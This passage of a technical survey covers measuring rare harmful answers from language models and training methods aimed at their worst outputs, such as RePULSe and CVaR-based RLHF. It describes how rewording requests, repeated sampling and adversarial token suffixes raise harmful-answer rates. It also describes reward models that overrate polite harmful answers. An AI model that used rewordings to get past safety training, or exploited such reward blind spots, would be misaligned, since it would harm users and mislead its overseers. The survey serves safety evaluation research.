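Ten samples from the proposal model might contain A twice, B twice and six refusals. The estimate is (2 × 0.0004 + 2 × 0.0001) / 10 = 0.0001, which equals the target's probability of harm. Ten samples from the target would almost certainly all be refusals.

As with Uesato and colleagues' failure predictor, the estimate is usually too low when the proposal model rarely produces one of the target's failures. Suppose there is also a harmful answer C, with a probability of 0.0001 under both models, so the true total is 0.0002. In 500 samples, C has a 95 percent chance of not appearing, and the estimate will then be about half the true value, with no sign that C was missed. If C does appear once, it adds 1/500, and the estimate is about ten times too high.

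Angell and colleagues compared estimates from 1,000 samples of the proposal model with estimates from 10,000 samples of the target, and the two generally agreed for all five models. They report that importance sampling matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would have a 95 percent chance of containing no harmful answers.

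They also tested the method on harmless but leading questions that might prompt Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B to flatter the user or invent facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer of the two faults.

Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the 10,000 ordinary samples are an imprecise standard for comparison. If ten of the 10,000 answers are harmful, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.05 to 0.18 percent. If only one is harmful, the interval runs from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. The comparison also leaves out requests for which ordinary sampling found no harmful answer. A request with a true rate of one in 100,000 would be included only if it produced a harmful answer, and ordinary sampling would then overestimate its rate at least tenfold. The agreement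 is therefore weak evidence that importance sampling is accurate for rates well below one in 10,000. For one request to Phi-4, the importance sampling estimate was five in a trillion, which no feasible amount of ordinary sampling could confirm.

Small changes in wording sometimes changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite each request 25 times, without any attempt to get around safeguards. To check the estimates, they took 100 requests and drew 100 new answers to each original and to its riskiest rewrite. The share of requests with a harmful answer rose from 11 percent with the original wording to 61 percent with the rewrite for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5 to 31 percent for Phi-4, and from 17 to 64 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. The rewrites mostly kept the original meaning, though at least one dropped the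 second of a request's two questions. A low rate of harmful answers to one wording is therefore poor evidence about other wordings of the same request.

### False alarms over 10,000 answers

All these results depend on the judge, a trained model that scores answers and so can have the same kinds of blind spots as a reward model. Repeated sampling also creates many chances for the judge to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags a fraction f of harmless answers, the chance that it flags at least one of N independent harmless answers is 1 − (1 − f)^N.

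| False-alarm rate per answer | Harmless requests flagged after 100 answers | Harmless requests flagged after 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | More than 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

Here a "harmless request" is one to which the model never gives a harmful answer. A judge that wrongly marks one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful could therefore produce a result much like the one for Qwen2.5-7B, even if that model had refused every time.

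Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, but they report no human check of the flagged answers. They print only one flagged answer to a harmful request, and it got 0.75, the lowest score that counts. That answer warns that the activity is illegal and then starts a list of general steps. The comparison with ordinary sampling can't catch most judge errors either, because both estimates use the same judge.

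The main evidence for the judge's accuracy comes from its developers. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) wrote or collected the 313 requests and trained the judge, a version of the small language model Gemma 2B. They compared its scores with the median rating from five people for each of 1,361 answers. The average difference was 0.084 on a scale from 0 to 1, the second-lowest of the nine automatic methods they tested. The judge gave an average score of 0.035 to answers that people rated completely harmless.

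That is good accuracy for comparing jailbreaks, which was the judge's purpose, but it leaves room for many false alarms. With an average of 0.035, as many as 4.7 percent of harmless answers could have scored 0.75 if the rest scored 0. Even if the judge had made no false alarms on 1,361 harmless answers, the rule of three would only give an upper bound of about one in 450 on the false-alarm rate. Lowering that bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 harmless answers with no false alarms. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) adds that high overall agreement with human labels can hide systematic errors on particular subsets of answers.

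False alarms by the judge can't fully explain the results in the first table if their rate was the same for every model and request. That rate could be no higher than about one in 50,000, because a higher rate would be expected to flag more than Olmo-3-7B's 17.9 percent of requests. Explaining Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percent would require a rate of about one in 7,400. But the rate may well differ between models, since each has its own style of refusing, and the judge may misread one style more often than another.

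The agreement between the two sampling methods also provides some indirect support. If most false alarms came from ordinary refusals, the less safe proposal model would produce those refusals no more often than the target does. Its 1,000 samples would usually contain no false alarms, and its estimates would often fall below those from 10,000 ordinary samples. This check doesn't help detect false alarms from vague or incoherent answers that the less safe model gives more often.

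### Repeated sampling under other judges

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared several judges on repeated answers. They asked an older model, Llama 2-7B, 50 harmful requests 100 times each, again without jailbreaks. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer depended heavily on who or what was judging:

| Judge | Requests with a harmful answer |
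|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases, counting any answer without one as harmful | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's scoring instructions | 50% |
| Informal reading by a person | About 42% |

With one answer per request, all three automatic judges had put this model's rate of harmful answers at zero. Repeated sampling does seem to uncover real failures, since a person who informally read the answers found harmful ones for about 21 of the 50 requests. Nguyen and colleagues describe that person's criteria as subjective, and they leave open how much of the increase comes from incoherent answers that the judge wrongly labels harmful.

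At 100 answers per request, the Qwen3-30B judge and the human reader differ by only about four requests. If those four were false alarms among the 29 requests with no real harmful answer, the judge would wrongly flag about one answer in 670. At that rate, it would flag practically every request after 10,000 answers each, so close agreement at 100 samples may be worthless as evidence that the judge is reliable at 10,000.

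Studies of jailbreaks give mixed evidence on whether repeated sampling finds truly harmful answers or false alarms. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by Schwinn and colleagues, used 6,442 answers with human-verified labels and found that judges did only slightly better than a coin flip, on average, in adversarial tests. Attacks that try many times and keep the best result benefited disproportionately from false alarms. However, *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) corrected its results for false alarms and still found clearly more harmful answers with repeated sampling than with single answers. Most successful runs contained several flagged answers, which are unlikely to all be mistakes. If each flag had an independent 20 percent chance of being wrong, three flags would all be wrong less than 1 percent of the time.

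Judges can also miss harmful answers, so the true number of requests with a harmful answer could be higher than the reported one. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing only the style of harmful answers could raise the share a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points.

People could check for false alarms with fairly little work, because they would only have to read flagged answers. For Olmo-3-7B, one reader could read the highest-scoring answer to each of the 56 flagged requests in a day. Checking for missed harm would take far more work, because people would have to search millions of answers that the judge rated safe.

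### Forecasting from a small evaluation

Importance sampling measures the risk of requests a developer already has, but developers also need to estimate the risk of requests users haven't made yet. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to forecast how risky the riskiest of up to 90,000 requests would be from a sample of as few as 100.

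Jones and colleagues take the probability p that a given request produces the harmful behavior and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). They assume that above some point, the share of requests exceeding a score shrinks exponentially as the score rises. The tail of a *Gumbel distribution* behaves this way, and it is one of three types of distribution that the largest of many random values tends to follow. They plot the logarithm of the share against the score, fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation, and extend the line to larger numbers of requests.

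In effect, whenever the number of requests grows tenfold, the value of −ln p for the riskiest request gets multiplied by a constant. Suppose an evaluation of 1,000 requests gives the first two rows below, so that the constant is 9/12, or 0.75:

| Riskiest request among | −ln p | p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 12 | 0.000006 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9 | 0.00012 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.75 | 0.0012 |
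| 100,000 (forecast) | 5.06 | 0.0063 |

The forecast is sensitive to the highest measured values. If the second row had been 8 instead of 9, the constant would be 0.67 and the last forecast would be 0.029, or 4.5 times as high.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100,000 machine-written requests for each of 19 topics. In most tests, p was the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be calculated without sampling. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast is ten times too high or too low.

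| Quantity forecast | Gumbel method | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among the new requests | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests with p above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance that at least one answer is harmful, with one answer per request | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The second row uses the probability of a key word instead of the whole sentence.

Forecasts of the highest p were within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent figure, the remaining 28 percent must have been off by more than three powers of ten on average. The Gumbel method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method, so it at least tends to err on the side of caution.

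A fixed sentence is only a proxy for harm, because the same instructions can be worded in many ways. Jones and colleagues therefore also ran a smaller test, sampling 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 requests and searching them for a key word. Forecasts of the highest p were off by only about 0.17 powers of ten on average, but the probabilities in this test were much larger, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale. When the highest p was below 0.5 in the evaluation and above 0.5 among the new requests, the forecast correctly exceeded 0.5 three quarters of the time.

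All these forecasts assume that new requests come from the same distribution as the evaluation. That assumption would fail if users reworded their requests in response to refusals or started applying the model to new tasks. The tests also covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of requests, but nobody has measured its error at that scale.

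Angell and colleagues made a simpler forecast from their own estimates. If a fraction F of evaluated requests have a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is 1 − F^n. With F = 0.999 and n = 500, that chance is 39 percent. The formula assumes that requests are independent and that their distribution doesn't change. It doesn't assume a Gumbel tail, but it can't predict a risk higher than any in the evaluation.

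The forecasting method was tested by randomly assigning 30 percent of the 7,725 rewrites to the evaluation and the rest to a simulated deployment, and the forecasts were close at several thresholds. But with 25 rewrites of every request, a random split would put versions of nearly every request on both sides. The test shows that the method can predict the risk of new wordings, which is easier than predicting the risk of new subjects.

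*The Great Pretender* (2026) describes another extrapolation method, SABER, which uses the results of 100 attempts at each request to predict what share of requests will have succeeded after 1,000 attempts each. It assumes that success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. This is a strong assumption about requests that produced no harmful answer in the first 100 attempts, because that is too few to distinguish a rate of one in 1,000 from zero.

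### Probabilities too small to sample

In 2024, Wu and Hilton studied an even harder version of the problem, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They estimated how often a model given random input, and always picking its most likely next token, would pick a particular token. A computer can recognize that token with certainty, so no judge is necessary, but real harm seldom comes down to a single token.

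A search for inputs that cause catastrophic behavior may fail. Partly for this reason, the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for methods that can estimate the risk of such behavior without finding an input that causes it, since these methods could detect a wider range of failures.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested two approaches from Wu and Hilton's work on small language models. One uses importance sampling to search for inputs that produce a particular token. For the rarest tokens, it often found no such inputs and estimated the probability as zero.

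The other approach splits each of the model's activations into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so 10,000 real activations give 100 million combinations. This assumes that the two parts are independent. Suppose a failure requires both parts to be extreme, and each is extreme once in 10,000 inputs. If the parts are independent, the failure rate is one in 100 million. If the same inputs make both parts extreme, the true rate is one in 10,000, and if no input makes both extreme, it is zero. Parulekar and Liu found that the method tends to overestimate the probability of rare events.

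It is hard to state the error of these methods in one number. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss,

true/estimate − ln(true/estimate) − 1,

which is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. For an estimate of zero it is infinite. To avoid this, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula that they fitted to known true probabilities. A developer facing an unknown risk wouldn't have those probabilities, so the resulting scores may not reflect the accuracy that the methods would have in use.

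Parulekar and Liu propose an error measure that stays finite at zero and a new estimator that splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. A one-in-a-billion event could become nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten. The estimator relies on a fitted distribution of activations that is assumed to resemble the real one. When the measure penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new estimator outperformed the recombination method on models with one and four layers and nearly tied with it on a two-layer model. When the measure penalized underestimates much more heavily, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate. The better choice depends on whether a missed danger or a false warning would do more harm.

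*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) presents another general framework for generating rare outputs and estimating their probability. Angell and colleagues point out that its experiments measured the readability of simple stories, so its accuracy on harmful answers is unknown.

### Why harmful answers survive training

Safety training made harmful answers uncommon in the models that Angell and colleagues tested but didn't eliminate them, unless nearly all the results were false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that training may make harmful behavior less likely without ruling it out. They are describing behavior and don't claim to know what happens inside the model.

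None of these studies traced a harmful answer to its cause in training. One possible cause is that reinforcement learning rarely sampled such answers. If it drew eight answers per prompt, a harmful answer with a probability of one in 1,000 would have only a 0.8 percent chance of appearing for a given prompt. But about 80 harmful answers would appear over 10,000 such prompts, so the critic would have had some opportunity to penalize them. It might have overrated those answers, or scored them correctly but with too little effect on the average. The training data could also be responsible if, for example, the safety examples covered some subjects or wordings poorly. The large differences between rewrites fit that explanation, but they would also fit a reward model that is sensitive to wording.

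A developer with access to the original reward model could narrow down the cause by using it to score the harmful answers found through repeated sampling. High scores would indicate that the reward model failed to penalize these answers, while low scores would point to sampling, averaging or gaps in the training prompts. The training records could then show whether similar answers had appeared during training. Importance sampling can provide answers for this test, and researchers have also tried using it to find bad outputs for training.

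## Training on the worst outputs of a language model

A harmful output can survive training even if the reward model scores it correctly, because the standard training method removes harmful outputs more slowly as they become rarer. Several research groups have tried to counter this by concentrating training on the lowest-scoring outputs.

### Why training slows as an output becomes rare

RLHF usually relies on *policy gradient* methods, which make an output more likely if it scores above average and less likely if it scores below. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, analyzed a simple version in which the policy stores a number, called a *logit*, for each possible output. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by dividing each output's exp(logit) by the sum over all outputs. With a learning rate of η, each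 update changes an output's logit by

η × output's probability × (output's reward − average reward).

Take a policy with only two outputs, a good one and a bad one that scores Δ points lower. If the bad output has probability p, each update works as follows:

1. The bad output's logit falls by ηp(1 − p)Δ, and the good output's logit rises by the same amount.
2. The gap between the logits, which is the logarithm of the odds, therefore widens by 2ηp(1 − p)Δ, or about 2ηΔp when p is small.
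3. A small change in the log-odds changes p by about p times as much, so p falls by about 2ηΔp².
4. The quantity 1/p therefore rises by about 2ηΔ, which is the same at every update.

If η = 0.05 and Δ = 10, then 1/p rises by about 1 per update. The bad output's probability falls from one half to one in a thousand after about 1,000 updates, and to one in a million after about a million. Lowering the bad output's reward enough to make the gap ten times as large has the same effect as training ten times as long.

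Mei and colleagues proved that with any fixed number of outputs, the gap between the policy's average reward and the best possible value shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates, and that only the constant factor can be improved. Their analysis uses exact gradients, so the slowdown would remain even if training could score every possible output at every step. Real training estimates the gradient from samples. With 250 outputs per batch, a one-in-a-million output would appear in about one batch in 4,000.

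The probabilities of a language model's outputs depend on shared parameters, so making one bad answer less likely may also make similar ones less likely. This could speed up training, but theory doesn't guarantee it. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) finds the same eventual 1/t rate for a simple policy with shared parameters, and notes that softmax policy gradient methods can take exponentially long in the worst case.

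The KL penalty also limits how rare a bad output can become. Suppose β = 2 and a bad output scores ten points below all the others. The best policy for the penalized objective still produces that output only about 150 times less often than the reference model does, however long training lasts.

### Severity within a group of responses

GRPO, the algorithm that Ye and colleagues used to train their student models, standardizes each score within a group of G responses to the same prompt. The result, called an *advantage*, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the response. If G − 1 responses get the same score and one scores S points lower, then

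bad response's distance below the mean = S(G − 1)/G

standard deviation = S√(G − 1)/G

bad response's advantage = −√(G − 1).

The severity S cancels out, so in a group of eight the advantage is always −2.65. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, proved that no response in any group can have an advantage larger than √(G − 1) in either direction. They also proved that as one score becomes more extreme, the differences among the other responses' advantages shrink to zero. For example, suppose seven responses score 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6:

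| Eighth response's score | Its advantage | Gap in advantage between a 6 and a 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.12 | 2.56 |
| −5 | −2.59 | 0.59 |
| −995 | −2.65 | 0.006 |

Lowering the eighth response's score from −5 to −995 hardly changes how strongly training discourages that response, but the model then learns almost nothing from the group about the other seven.

Trivial differences in reward can also get as much weight as large ones. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, points out that one slightly different reward in an otherwise equal group gets the same advantage as a complete success among failures. When the differences are as small as the noise in the rewards, the noise determines which responses training encourages.

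In the two-output example, normalization replaces the reward gap Δ with √(G − 1), so 1/p rises by about 2η√(G − 1) per update. Training would therefore remove a fatal dose and a spelling mistake at the same speed if they were equally common and the other outputs in each group had equal scores.

*Where Groups Split* (2026) gives the probability that all G responses in a group get the same pass-or-fail reward as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the probability that a response passes. When all the rewards are the same, every advantage is zero. If a failure occurs in one response in a million and groups have eight responses, only about one group in 125,000 would include a failure.

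One variant, Dr. GRPO, skips the division by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that this leaves the score minus the group's mean. The response that scored −995 would then have an advantage of −875, which reflects its severity but could also destabilize training. Pass-or-fail rewards contain no information about severity, so skipping the division can't restore it, and it makes a lone failure count for less. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows by calculation that a lone success's advantage becomes almost three times smaller in a group of eight and up to ten times smaller in groups of 64 to 128. The same reduction applies to a lone failure by symmetry.

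### A second model that learns to produce bad outputs

If bad outputs are too rare for the policy to learn from, another model can supply them. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, by Stephen Zhao and colleagues, introduces a method called RePULSe that trains such a model alongside the policy. RePULSe adds a second term to the usual loss:

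loss = standard RLHF loss + c × average of log policy(y) over bad outputs y.

Lowering the second term makes the bad outputs less likely, and the number c sets how much it counts. The bad outputs come from a target distribution:

target(y) is proportional to policy(y) × exp(−k × reward(y)).

The exponential gives more weight to outputs with low rewards, and the factor policy(y) gives more weight to the bad outputs that the policy is more likely to produce. Suppose an output has a probability of one in a million and its reward is ten points below that of every other output. It makes up about 2 percent of the target distribution when k = 1 and 99.8 percent when k = 2.

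Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so Zhao and colleagues train a proposal model to approximate it and correct the remaining mismatch with importance sampling. The proposal model is a full language model that can start as a copy of the policy. They train it to reduce KL(target ‖ proposal), which heavily penalizes missing parts of the target, because they want to find as many kinds of bad output as possible.

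In the two-output example, the new term removes the slowdown as long as the target consists almost entirely of the bad output. Each update then increases the log-odds against the bad output by an extra 2ηc, however small p is. With η = 0.05 and c = 0.1, p falls by about 1 percent per update. Reducing p from one in a thousand to one in a million would take about 700 updates instead of about a million.

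Zhao and colleagues first tried ordinary reinforcement learning on the bad outputs, but the policy soon learned to write bad outputs that were not quite the worst. If three bad outputs score −9, −8 and −7, their average is −8, so the output that scored −7 is above average and training makes it more likely. RePULSe avoids this by lowering the probability of every output drawn from the target distribution.

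### The two-token experiment

The clearest test used DistilGPT2, a small language model, and a single prompt, "This man is a." The model could add at most two tokens, and a toxicity classifier provided its reward. Zhao and colleagues counted an output as bad if it contained a token from a short list, mostly swear words. With so few possible outputs, they could calculate the total probability of a bad one exactly instead of estimating it from samples.

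Two standard policy gradient methods quickly reduced this probability early in training but then made little further progress. With RePULSe, the probability kept falling and ended much lower. All the methods reached nearly the same average reward, so a developer who watched only the average would have seen almost no difference.

By the end of training, the policy mostly wrote neutral phrases such as "member member," while the proposal model wrote the same nouns followed by a vulgar word. The repetition was possible because this version had no KL penalty to keep the language natural. With a strong KL penalty, the policy wrote more varied phrases, such as "college professor," and RePULSe still produced fewer bad outputs than a comparison method with a similar average return (reward minus the KL penalty).

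This experiment is unusually informative because its word list identifies bad outputs independently of the reward model. However, it covers only one prompt and a handful of words, all of which a computer can recognize.

### Larger models and their costs

Zhao and colleagues also trained two chat models on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. These models can produce far too many outputs to check against a list, so the researchers counted an output as bad if the reward model scored it below a threshold. They read examples to choose thresholds below which most outputs were egregiously bad.

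| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Parameters | 135 million | 1 billion |
| Longest output | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Score that counts as bad | Below −5 | Below −7 |
| KL coefficient β | 0.2 | 2 |
| Test outputs per training run | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Training runs per configuration | 10 | 5 |

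With a KL penalty, the policy with the highest average return still produces some bad outputs, so any policy that produces fewer must have a lower return. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared each method's best combinations of return and bad-output rate. RePULSe achieved better combinations with both models, but with the smaller model only at low rates of bad outputs.

One comparison method left sampling unchanged and subtracted from the reward a penalty that grew exponentially as the score fell. This addresses the averaging failure but not the sampling failure, since a harsh penalty has no effect on an output that is never sampled. RePULSe did better than this method, which suggests that finding bad outputs matters as well as penalizing them heavily.

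In preliminary tests with another version of the penalty, a fixed penalty on outputs scoring below −3 reduced the rate of outputs below −5 more than a penalty that started at −5. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the policy generalized from the larger set of examples, which included milder failures.

The bad outputs in these experiments were still far more common than one in a million. As a second measure, the researchers calculated CVaR over the worst 0.01 percent of the smaller model's outputs and the worst 0.3 percent of the larger model's. They chose those fractions so that the outputs would score similarly to those below the thresholds, which implies bad-output rates of very roughly one in 10,000 and three in 1,000. Even ten runs of 50,000 outputs each, with no bad output in any of them, would only support an upper bound of about one in 170,000.

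The researchers also attacked the trained models with an algorithm that searches for a string of tokens to add to a harmful request. An attack counted as successful if any of 1,000 answers scored below the threshold. RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate, but the test used only ten requests.

RePULSe takes about twice as much computation per step, because both the policy and the proposal model generate outputs. To keep the comparison fair, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same total number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the policy. This did little harm because the policies had almost stopped improving. But with weaker KL penalties, training took longer to converge, and RePULSe did much worse than standard methods that had made twice as many updates. The researchers expect it to catch up with enough training, but haven't shown this.

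Scaling up may also make the search harder, because a well-trained chat model might produce so few bad outputs that the proposal model has almost no examples to learn from. The proposal model also has to keep finding new kinds of failure as the policy unlearns old ones. One way of training it could create a feedback loop in which it repeatedly writes the same output to a prompt and training makes that output even more likely. The loss used in the main experiments avoids this loop but doesn't guarantee variety. A successful proposal model would also be a security risk, since a capable model trained to write harmful answers would be dangerous if someone stole or released it.

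### Training on the worst fraction of a batch

CVaR methods train on the worst outputs that the policy itself produces, so they need no proposal model. RAIL took a similar approach with simulated robots. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to RLHF with a method called RA-RLHF, which aims to maximize the CVaR of the return.

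The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training uses only the lowest-scoring ones. Chaudhary and colleagues phase this in so that the policy can also learn from good responses. With a batch of 100 and α = 40 percent, training starts with all 100 responses and ends with the worst 40.

This procedure ranks responses across the whole batch, so if a few prompts cause all the harm, it selects those prompts whenever they appear. The objective Liu and colleagues describe ranks responses within each prompt, so it would give those prompts no extra weight.

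Chaudhary and colleagues tested RA-RLHF on three tasks using GPT-2 (117 million parameters). In one, the model had to finish IMDB film reviews in a positive tone. In the other two, it had to continue texts from the Jigsaw and RealToxicityPrompts datasets without toxic language. The table gives average scores (higher is better) on the most negative or toxic prompts, with standard deviations over three training runs where available.

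| Model | IMDB | Jigsaw | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | −2.47 | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| After RLHF | −1.16 ± 0.37 | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.56 ± 0.08 |
| After RA-RLHF | −0.44 ± 0.51 | 2.06 ± 0.06 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |

RA-RLHF had the highest average on all three tasks. The IMDB result is the least certain because the difference from RLHF is only about twice its standard error. In one IMDB run with the much larger 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, RA-RLHF scored −1.11 and RLHF scored −1.51.

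The improvement came with a small loss of fluency. *Perplexity* measures how poorly a model predicts a fixed set of texts, so lower is better. On positive reviews, it was 44.3 for GPT-2 after RLHF and 47.4 after RA-RLHF. Shrinking the tail from 40 to 20 percent raised both the average reward and the perplexity.

The "tail" in this table consists of difficult prompts, and the score is an average over the responses to them. A model could score well and still write something terrible once in 10,000 responses to these prompts. The tail used in training was also broad, with α = 40 percent, so a bad response gets at most 2.5 times its usual weight.

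A much smaller tail would waste most of the samples, because the model has to generate each response before anyone can tell whether it belongs in the tail. Collecting 1,000 tail examples takes 2,500 responses at α = 40 percent, 100,000 at 1 percent and a billion at one in a million. Training on fewer examples instead would make the gradient noisier. If a real failure occurs once in a million responses, the worst response in a batch of 100 will also almost always be harmless.

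Zhao and colleagues note that earlier work on CVaR improved efficiency by sampling difficult situations more often. That work relied on problems with a known mathematical solution or a setting that researchers could adjust to produce bad outcomes directly. Language models have no such setting for rare harmful answers, so RePULSe has to learn a proposal model.

### One model for many tail fractions

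Developers also have to choose the tail fraction before training. In September 2026, Liu and colleagues presented a policy that takes this fraction, α, as an input, so users can choose a cautious or a more relaxed setting without retraining. A small network converts α into weights for combining five sets of adjustments to the model's attention parameters. For Pythia-70M, a model with about 70 million parameters, this increases the parameter count by 1 percent and makes training about 8 percent slower.

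Their training method also uses every response, instead of discarding those outside the tail. A second network predicts the threshold η in the CVaR formula for each prompt and tail fraction, and each response's value is η minus 1/α times its shortfall. In the earlier example of ten responses, α is 20 percent and η is 2. The response that scored −10 gets a value of −58, and the other nine, which scored from 2 to 9, each get 2. Subtracting the average value of −4 leaves −54 for the bad response and +6 for each of the others. The others still help the policy learn what to do instead, but training no longer distinguishes a response that scored 9 from one that scored 2.

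Liu and colleagues trained the policy on tails of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent, then tested it on the fractions in between. The table shows some of the results for Pythia-70M. Scores on the safety task measure how harmless the answers are, and scores on the IMDB task are the probability that a review is positive.

| Model | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | IMDB, worst 20% | IMDB, worst 80% |
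|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained for the task | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| RA-RLHF with a 10% tail | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| RA-RLHF with a 90% tail | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Separate RA-RLHF model for each tail | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Risk-conditioned policy | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The single policy almost matched separate models trained for each tail fraction, with differences much smaller than the variation across five training runs.

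RA-RLHF with a 90 percent tail, which is close to ordinary average-based training, may be an example of the averaging failure. It greatly improved the IMDB score over the worst 80 percent of responses, but the score over the worst 20 percent fell from 0.52 to 0.29. That decline is uncertain because the standard deviation across runs was 0.25.

Liu and colleagues checked the scores independently by having another language model, Gemma 4 31B, rate the answers for safety. On the safety task, it preferred the separately trained models to the single policy slightly more than half the time, which agrees with the reward model's small differences. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation would be more convincing.

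They also have no general way to choose α. They report that fields such as energy often use values between 1 and 10 percent, but their own results begin at 10 percent.

### Mislabeled comparisons in the tail

Giving more weight to bad outcomes also gives more weight to mistakes about them. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, studied what happens when an adversary reverses some of the human comparisons. They use another definition of CVaR, as the lowest weighted average reward possible with weights that lie between 0 and 1/α and average 1. The lowest average comes from giving the worst outcomes the maximum weight, so an error in the reward for one of those outcomes can count up to 1/α times as much as in an ordinary average.

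Suppose some reversed comparisons lead a reward model to overrate one kind of response by 10 points. These responses make up 0.5 percent of the total and stay in the worst 1 percent despite the error. The error raises the average reward by only 0.05 points, but it raises CVaR at α = 1 percent by 5 points. A policy's worst outputs could then appear much better than they are.

Ni and Lai proved an upper limit on how much CVaR a learner loses, in total, compared with the best policy. Apart from smaller terms and logarithms, the limit is

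(d/κ) × √(K/α) + (d/κ) × C/α.

Here K is the number of comparisons, C is the number that the adversary reverses, d is the number of features that determine the reward, and κ measures how strongly people's choices depend on reward differences. Reducing α from 100 percent to 1 percent multiplies the first term, the loss from limited data, by 10 and the second term, the loss from reversed labels, by 100. Since this is an upper limit, actual losses could be much smaller.

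One remedy is to give less weight to comparisons involving unfamiliar combinations of features, where one wrong label could change the reward estimate the most. In a small synthetic problem with α = 20 percent, an adversary reversed 20 of 6,000 comparisons. Across four kinds of attack, the total loss averaged between 2,603 and 2,700 with this weighting and between 5,367 and 5,505 without it.

This remedy could make blind spots harder to fix. A rare kind of response is likely to have unfamiliar features, so the method would rely less on the few correct labels for it, not only on the reversed ones. It also needs an upper limit on the number of reversed labels, and Ni and Lai haven't tested it on a language model.

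### Harmful outputs with good scores

Like the CVaR methods, RePULSe depends on the reward model to identify the worst outputs. If the reward model scores a harmful output well, RePULSe's target distribution gives that output no more weight than a harmless one with the same score and probability. The rest of the training may even make the harmful output more common.

The reward model can also give very low scores to outputs that aren't harmful. RePULSe's proposal model learned to write harmful answers to harmful requests, but it tended toward nonsense on ordinary questions. Zhao and colleagues set their thresholds low partly to avoid counting nonsensical or irrelevant text as dangerous, and they acknowledge that this made them miss some undesirable outputs. If a reward model gave one in 1,000 harmless outputs a very low score, those outputs would outnumber correctly scored failures that occur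 once in a million outputs by about 1,000 to 1.

Evaluations that use the same reward model as training miss the same errors. For example, suppose a reference model can respond to a dangerous request in three ways, and the reward model overrates harmful answers that sound polite. The last column gives the probabilities under the policy that maximizes the standard RLHF objective with β = 1.

| Response | Score | Before training | After training |
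|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | 98% | 97.3% |
| Blunt harmful answer | −8 | 1% | 0.0001% |
| Polite harmful answer | 2 | 1% | 2.7% |

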